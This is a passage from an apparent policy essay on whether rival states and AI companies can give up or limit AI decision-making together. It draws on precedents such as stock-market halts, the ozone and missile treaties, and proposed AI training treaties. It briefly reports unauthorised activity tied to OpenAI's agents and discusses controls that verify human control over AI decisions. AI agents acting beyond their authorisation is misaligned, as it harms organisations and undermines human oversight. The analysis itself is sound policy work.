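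Whether acting alone is futile depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. Better containment at OpenAI protects organisations like these from its agents even if no other company improves. Acting alone is more likely to be futile if the danger is a single catastrophe that any developer could cause. Lifland thinks making such risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

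The futility argument also assumes that one company's conduct does not change what the others do. After Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Amodei claims that competition for staff helps spread good practices, because companies notice what recruits say attracted them to rivals. He has an obvious interest in this account, and copying a policy document is much easier than copying a pause. But if even a few competitors follow, acting alone does more than reduce the risk from one company.

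Anthropic's delay came nine months after it refused to commit to acting alone, so dropping the pledge did not mean it would never act alone. But a voluntary pause is much less useful to a rival than a promise. Nobody could have planned around Anthropic's, and the company can end it at any time. If A withdrew its tax system on those terms, the next minister could reverse the decision without breaking any rule.

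### Europe postpones its own rules

A law is harder to change than a company's policy, and it binds competitors in the same market. The EU's AI Act was due to impose most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that scores people for loans, in August 2026. These include the Article 14 duty to design systems for human oversight. But in July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It delayed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

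Competitiveness was an official reason for the wider package. The European Commission presented it in November 2025 as part of a drive to simplify regulation, after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind economically. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI rules. The Commission initially said there would be no pause, but proposed one four months later.

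The Commission's main stated reason for the new dates themselves was practical. Official guidance and the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. A bank would have had to prove that people could properly oversee its lending software before anyone had settled what counted as proof. These delays would have been a problem even if Europe had no foreign competitors.

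The two reasons are hard to separate, because unclear rules are also expensive, and the Commission argued that the delays would raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The Commission's original proposal fits the practical explanation fairly well. The duties would have started once standards and other support were available, or on the later dates at the latest. But lawmakers could have responded to late standards by putting more money and staff into writing them. They chose to allow more time instead, which suggests that business pressure also mattered.

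The Omnibus is therefore moderate evidence that competition weakens AI law, but no evidence that competition destroys it. The duties are still law, and they also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so European banks do not have to compete at home against lenders exempt from them. If the EU postpones the duties again once the standards are ready, the practical explanation for the delay will look much weaker.

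Like Anthropic's pledge, the high-risk duties changed before they applied. The same could happen in A, which would also need years between announcing that it will withdraw AI's authority over its tax system and doing so. Businesses that expected to lose from the change would be lobbying against it before any citizens had benefited.

### Two constitutional clauses

Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. In 2009 Germany added a limit on public borrowing, known as the debt brake, to its constitution. It restricts the federal government's structural deficit, which excludes the effects of booms and recessions, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Amending the constitution requires two thirds of the votes in both chambers of parliament.

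The limit withstood domestic pressure. It allowed exceptions for emergencies, which governments used during the pandemic. But in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The coalition then struggled to agree on a budget, and it collapsed a year later in a dispute over spending and debt.

Germany did relax its borrowing limit for defence. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it amended the constitution to allow a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces. In March 2025, with American support for Europe in doubt, parliament went further and exempted defence and certain other security spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit. German GDP was about 4.3 trillion euros in 2024, so the ordinary limit allowed about 15 billion euros of borrowing. If Germany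 spends 2 per cent of GDP on defence, the exemption allows about 43 billion more, and the amount grows with the defence budget.

Although the change required a two-thirds majority, both chambers approved it within three weeks of the party leaders' announcement. The leaders put the amendment to the outgoing parliament because parties that might have blocked it had won more than a third of the seats in the new one. The same package created a 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects, much of which had little to do with Russia. An outside threat can thus help a government loosen a rule for purposes unrelated to that threat.

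Austria has kept its ban on nuclear power since 1978. In a referendum that year, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected the opening of a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power by ordinary law. In 1999 it put the ban into a constitutional law. Parliament can amend that law with two thirds of the votes in the lower house, but it has left the ban in place, even when energy prices rose sharply in 2022.

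The Austrian ban is easier to keep. Hydropower supplies more than half of Austria's electricity, and the country can import more from its neighbours, some of which run nuclear plants. It therefore gives up less than a country that had to do without the electricity. A nuclear power station also would not help Austria defend itself against an invasion. The two countries' amendment rules are similar enough that they probably do not explain why only one of the clauses survived.

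| Rule | Cost of compliance | How hard it is to change | Threat from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Very high at later levels | Easy: the company's board decides | Rival AI developers | Dropped before the hardest levels applied |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Moderate, but uncertain without standards | Moderate: an ordinary EU law | Foreign economic competition | Postponed before the duties applied |
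| German debt limit | High when the government wants to rearm | Hard: two thirds in both chambers | Russia, and doubts about American protection | Loosened for defence |
| Austrian nuclear ban | Low, thanks to hydropower and imports | Hard: two thirds in the lower house | Little that nuclear power would reduce | Kept |

Four cases can't show how much each factor matters. In the only case where the rule survived unchanged, complying required little sacrifice and there was little relevant threat, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. The German case does show that making a law hard to amend is not enough to protect it when a large majority believes the country's safety is at stake.

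Another important difference between Austria and A is that the Zwentendorf plant never produced electricity, so Austrians did not have to give up a supply they already relied on. A's position would be closer to Austria's if parliament banned AI from a field before anyone had used it there. The difference grows as A's inspectors retire.

Austria's constitutional ban on nuclear plants also bears on whether acting alone is futile. An accident at the Czech plant at Temelín, not far from the border, could harm Austrians despite the ban. Austria has kept the ban, which protects its people from accidents at plants of their own, and has gone to the EU's courts to challenge public subsidies for nuclear plants in other countries. A could likewise withdraw an unreliable system of its own while continuing to press B over the harm that B's systems cause.

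A's tax office could be in a position like Austria's if parliament acted early and kept enough inspectors. A clause that only required A to keep training inspectors would cost even less, and no majority would have to choose between it and the country's safety. A clause that took AI out of air defence would be more like the German debt limit. Two thirds of A's parliament might support it in a quiet year and then, in a crisis with B, vote within weeks to remove it.

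## Whether rivals can withdraw together

A's parliament would have less reason to repeal such a clause in a crisis if B had returned the same decisions to its own officers. States have rarely disarmed together in this way, but American stock exchanges, which compete for the same trades, do halt trading together for a few minutes at a time. They adopted the practice in response to a crash.

### The Flash Crash and the common halt

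On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Many exchanges and private venues trade the same shares, mostly by computer. The New York Stock Exchange had a safeguard that slowed trading in a share when its price moved too far, to give more buyers time to come forward, but computers on other venues kept trading the same share at full speed.

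The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash. Their staff's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) considered whether the New York Stock Exchange's trading pauses had made the fall worse. Orders that would have waited there could instead be executed immediately at other venues, where few buyers might be left. Some people in the industry believed this had happened, while others thought the pauses had attracted buyers and softened the fall.

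The first theory did not hold up well. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, reported that trading firms had noticed New York's pauses but had no difficulty trading around them. The bigger problem was that many firms had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times and worked in different ways. Firms stopped buying because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens. Shares in Procter & Gamble, already down 23 per cent, were down 36 per cent a minute later. Berman compared the market to a stadium, where everyone can see if all the spectators sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand.

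The crash is therefore weak evidence that one cautious exchange drives business to its rivals, and better evidence that uncoordinated pauses can do harm. The main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, by contrast, traded on a single market, whose software stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. The price then rebounded. This doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but nobody could get around the pause by trading the same contract elsewhere.

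Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that the exchanges had proposed (SEC, 2010). It required every exchange to pause trading in certain shares if their price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. The law firm Kelley Drye's note to clients, *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010), describes these pauses as simultaneous. A later plan, outlined in *SEC Approves Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*, also bound brokers that match their customers' orders internally.

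The SEC first approved market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of the previous year. They were not triggered in 2010 because they required a fall of 10 per cent and the market fell by 9. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012) approved lower triggers. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent now stops trading everywhere for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day.

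The new halts were first used on four days in March 2020. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through despite the halts. The SEC saw no sign that the halts did harm, but called the evidence that they calmed the market "not conclusive". Competitors can evidently stop together, though it is less clear how much good this did.

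Stock exchanges can stop trading together because they share a regulator. The U.S. Code's *§ 78k–1* allows the SEC to "authorize or require" exchanges to act jointly, so each exchange knows that its rivals will stop too. The exchanges proposed the rules themselves, which suggests that they were in something like an assurance game, where each is willing to stop if the others do. They may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules from someone else.

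States A and B have no regulator above them, and creating one might leave them with an authority that neither could dismiss. Their task is also much harder than halting trading. A trading halt lasts 15 minutes and stops human traders as well as machines, but A and B would have to keep their software out of certain decisions for years while people continued to make those decisions.

### Setting the terms

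Joint withdrawal would give air defence officers no more time to decide, so A and B would do better to start by withdrawing AI's authority over the choice of targets for artillery and attack drones.

The rivals would first have to agree on when the duty to withdraw begins. The trigger for a stock market halt is a number that anyone can look up, so no exchange can delay the halt by disputing it. If a treaty required withdrawal once a system proved unsafe, the parties could dispute whether that had happened, as they could under a similar national law, so a fixed date is better. A and B could also agree on a public event, such as either side's software striking a hospital, but they might then argue over which side had fired.

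A trigger can also turn out to be too high, as the 10 per cent threshold did in 2010. Under the rules approved in 2022, the exchanges must review the arrangement whenever the market falls by 5 per cent, even if no halt follows. A and B could likewise review their treaty after near misses instead of waiting for a disaster.

Each state would make its withdrawal conditional on the other's, and could limit its risk by moving in small steps. Suppose states A and B each have 100 artillery units and return ten a month to human control, after inspecting the ten that the other converted the month before. If B cheats in the first month, A has slowed only a tenth of its artillery and can stop. If they had agreed to convert everything on one day, A might have discovered the cheating only after all its artillery was at a disadvantage. Anthropic's conditional promises lack this protection because the company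 made them on its own and no rival is reciprocating step by step.

Withdrawing in steps is harder when more than two states are involved. Each can hope that the others will withdraw without it, and a treaty between two states is worth less to both if a hostile neighbour keeps its software.

### Getting enough states to join

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties countries would join and keep when nobody can force them to. He concluded that a treaty can attract many members when it achieves little more than its members would have achieved separately, but when cooperation would make a large difference, only a few countries may find it worth staying in.

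Even if every state would gain from all of them withdrawing authority from AI, each may gain more by keeping its own AI in authority while the others withdraw. Suppose there are 20 states, and a state that withdraws loses 10 units of benefit, but each withdrawal reduces spillover harm enough to give every state, including the one withdrawing, 4 units. If all 20 withdraw, each gains 20 × 4 − 10, or 70 units. But if one state kept its AI in authority while the other 19 withdrew, it would gain 76, because it would avoid losing 10 units and give up only 4.

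In a model with 20 states, each state that withdraws authority from AI gives every state a benefit of 4 and loses 10 itself. A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2, and if one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop and the one that left gets nothing. With four members, each gets 6, but a member that leaves gets 12 because the other three continue, so the treaty is unstable. Only three of the 20 states therefore withdraw authority, and most of the possible gain is lost.

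The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem, and every member of the United Nations has now ratified it. Barrett largely credits its trade rules. Members had to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later stopped importing goods from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The treaty also took effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

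Adding a trade rule to the model can make joining the treaty worthwhile. Suppose the rule restricts trade between members and outsiders, so that each state loses 1 for every state on the other side. If 13 states are already members, another that joins loses 6 by withdrawing authority from AI and 6 in trade with the remaining outsiders, for a total of 12. If it stays out, it loses 13 in trade with the members, so it joins. With only 12 members, it would stay out. A treaty that takes effect once 14 states have ratified it can therefore keep its members and attract the other six. The trade rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the minimum membership assures each state that it won't be bound unless enough others are too.

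The threat to stop trading works only if other states believe it, and they may doubt it because stopping also hurts the states that carry it out. Barrett argues that the threat was believable in this case, since members that kept trading would have seen production move abroad and the same chemicals come back as imports. Similarly, if A and its partners require human decisions on household loans, they already have a reason to shut out foreign banks that approve loans by software, because those banks would otherwise take customers from domestic ones.

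But a country's exports often show no sign that AI helped produce or deliver them. A shirt looks the same whether or not AI scheduled the lorry that took it to port. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem when they considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and they decided this was not feasible. Trade rules could therefore cover services such as lending, or supplies such as advanced chips, more easily than they could cover everything an automated economy produces.

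The ozone treaty also had unusually favourable conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country followed. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, and rich countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. No such cost-benefit estimate exists for withdrawing AI from an army, and a government that thinks it would lose a war by doing so won't be persuaded by the loss of some trade.

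### A proposed treaty on AI training

The most detailed plan for joint restraint on AI covers the development of new models, not the withdrawal of authority from existing ones. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Other powerful states could join them later.

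They chose these leaders because of who could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. It would also deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside, which serves much the same purpose as the ozone treaty's trade rules.

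The proposed limits depend on the amount of computation used to train a model:

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Several models available in 2025 had already used more than 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is strict. The coalition would try to find every large stock of AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites (16 H100s were worth about half a million dollars in 2025). Its members would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers' tips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

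The plan also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without asking permission. The ban would rely on interviews with researchers, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Enforcement would be easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

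Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty now. They suggest starting by exchanging information and building up to the full restrictions. They also concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but consider uncontrolled superintelligence a greater threat to freedom.

### Checking who decides

The treaty in this plan aims to preserve the use of existing AI, so A's tax system would carry on as before. Some of the plan's features would still suit a treaty on withdrawal. A small group of powerful states could start the treaty, add members and put pressure on outsiders. Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal that an officer's approval is a formality just as effectively as they could reveal a secret laboratory.

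Counting chips helps much less with verifying limits on delegated authority than with verifying limits on training. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers, but delegated authority has no comparable physical sign. The same computer can run the same model whether it recommends a target to an officer or sends the firing order directly to the gun, and the difference may lie in one setting or in how carefully the officer reads the screen. Even if inspectors could tell that a chip was running an existing model rather than training a new one, they would still not know whether the officer or the model was making the decision. Scher and colleagues think that controls on how people use finished models would need "more invasive measures" than their plan contains.

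In civilian government, a rival can detect some forms of cheating with simple arithmetic. Suppose B reports that 2,000 inspectors now make its 10 million tax assessments a year. If each works 1,600 hours, they have about 19 minutes per assessment, which is believable if most returns are simple. If B makes 100 million assessments with the same staff, they have less than two minutes per assessment, and software is probably still deciding. Foreign auditors could also pick a few hundred returns at random and ask the official who signed each one to explain it. Citizens could do some of this checking by appealing their assessments.

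Military inspections face two further difficulties. Suppose B secretly lets software choose targets in 20 of its 100 artillery units, and A's inspectors visit ten units at random. They have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 20. But if B can switch control back to officers in ten minutes and the inspectors need three hours to get from the airport to the base, they may find officers choosing the targets in every unit they visit. The inspectors would also see how well B's artillery works, which B may refuse to allow.

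Records could help with the first of these problems if the two sides agree on their form in advance. After the Flash Crash, the SEC had legal access to the exchanges' data, but a dedicated team needed about three months to assemble the share-trading records because every exchange kept them differently. The CFTC needed only a few weeks for the futures contract, which traded on one market. A and B could require every gun to keep a sealed log of who approved each shot and when. A log showing 40 approvals in a minute by one officer would suggest that the officer was barely reviewing them, although B could still forge the logs or keep some guns off the list.

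Inspectors only need to catch large violations of the agreement before those violations can decide a war. No realistic inspection would reassure A if B could win by converting five units overnight, but even an imperfect system might give enough warning if B had to convert 80 and train for months to use them well. Verification is therefore most promising where cheating is slow or has to involve many people, which is truer of taxation than of targeting.

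### Restraint by threat of sabotage

States that can't check each other's promises might still restrain each other by force. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already happening in AI development, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can secretly degrade its training runs, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The threat of these attacks should deter states from trying.

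The proposal doesn't require states to sign a treaty or trust a rival's word. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommend measures to make it safer, such as building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see into them, and telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate. The last two require some of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace.

The main objection is that nobody knows which AI projects would justify a strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a large training run might produce a better customer-service program or a decisive weapon, and a rival may have to guess which. It may start a war over a harmless project if it strikes too early, or lose the chance to strike if it waits for proof. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining these thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.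 Their defenders can reply that a vague threshold may make states more cautious, as it sometimes did in the Cold War.

Sabotage is even less suited to withdrawing authority from systems in use. If A disabled the software that B's artillery relied on, B would probably treat it as the opening of an attack, since an enemy planning an invasion would do the same. A would also have to disable the software where it gives orders but not where it only advises officers, which may be impossible from outside. And A can't use sabotage to train B's staff to do the work by hand, so B would more likely repair the system and protect it better.

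The two plans partly overlap. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions against a state that pursues superintelligence, but they allow for action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work if those fail. A treaty makes it clearer what would trigger such action, because members have agreed in writing on what counts as a violation and have inspectors to report it.

### What companies and governments have agreed

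On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their most advanced models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

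The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, likened it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The stock exchanges also wrote their own rules, but the SEC then made those rules compulsory for everyone, so a firm that followed them knew its competitors had to as well. The outside audits could serve as verification if the companies shared the results. For now, a company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment, and the reported terms do not require anyone to return decisions from AI to people.

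The United States and China have agreed to less in writing. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a crisis, such as one country's software sinking the other's ship, the first country could use the channel to say immediately that it had not ordered the attack and to offer evidence. But the channel would not commit either country to putting a person back in charge.

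Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump, who in September had dismissed the idea of governing AI with Xi, said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included this in a written statement after the talks.

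The missing text matters because "involved" can mean very different things. An officer who approves every target is involved, and so is one who switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets until evening. If the United States read the promise the second way and China read it the first, each could keep its word as it understood it and accuse the other of cheating. In a narrower precedent, Xi and President Biden both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024, according to the White House. Neither country gave up much, since each already had good reason to keep that decision with people.

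United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva since 2014 under a convention that restricts particular weapons, have produced more precise language. An expert group's draft essentially describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without a person intervening. A's air defence system would fit this description. Countries could more easily dispute whether it covers a drone that steers itself towards a tank chosen by its pilot.

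The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the talks have not led to a treaty. The General Assembly decides by majority. In November 2025, one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The supporters could write a treaty without them, as other governments did for landmines, but the states that most need reassurance about each other may never join such a treaty.

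### When a neighbour becomes a threat

Treaties, like the German debt limit, can give way when a government fears for its country's safety. More than 160 countries joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. They argued that Russia's war in Ukraine had made the region more dangerous and that they should not deny themselves a weapon their likely attacker could use.

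All five followed the withdrawal rules, which require six months' notice. A state that is at war when the notice period ends must stay in until the fighting stops. The drafters presumably wanted to keep countries from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to, but the rule also gives a nervous government a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way. It declared that it was suspending its obligations, which the convention does not provide for.

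These departures are limited evidence about joint withdrawal, because Russia had never given up its own mines. The five countries had in effect given up theirs alone, since the treaty did not bind the neighbour they feared. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so fear of Russia was not enough by itself to make a country leave. Most other members stayed too, but few of them face a comparable threat.

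A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union, which shows that rivals can withdraw together even when they deeply distrust each other. Each side gave up a whole class of weapons already in service, on condition that the other did the same. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each had sent inspectors to the other's bases to check. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied.

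Under the missile treaty, a state that wanted its missiles back had to spend years building new ones, which gave the other side a chance to notice. That delay would be hard to reproduce in an agreement on AI, because an army can simply switch its old software back on. A and B could create some of the same delay by removing the equipment that carries the software's orders to the guns and destroying it in front of each other's inspectors. Either would then need months to manufacture and install replacements.
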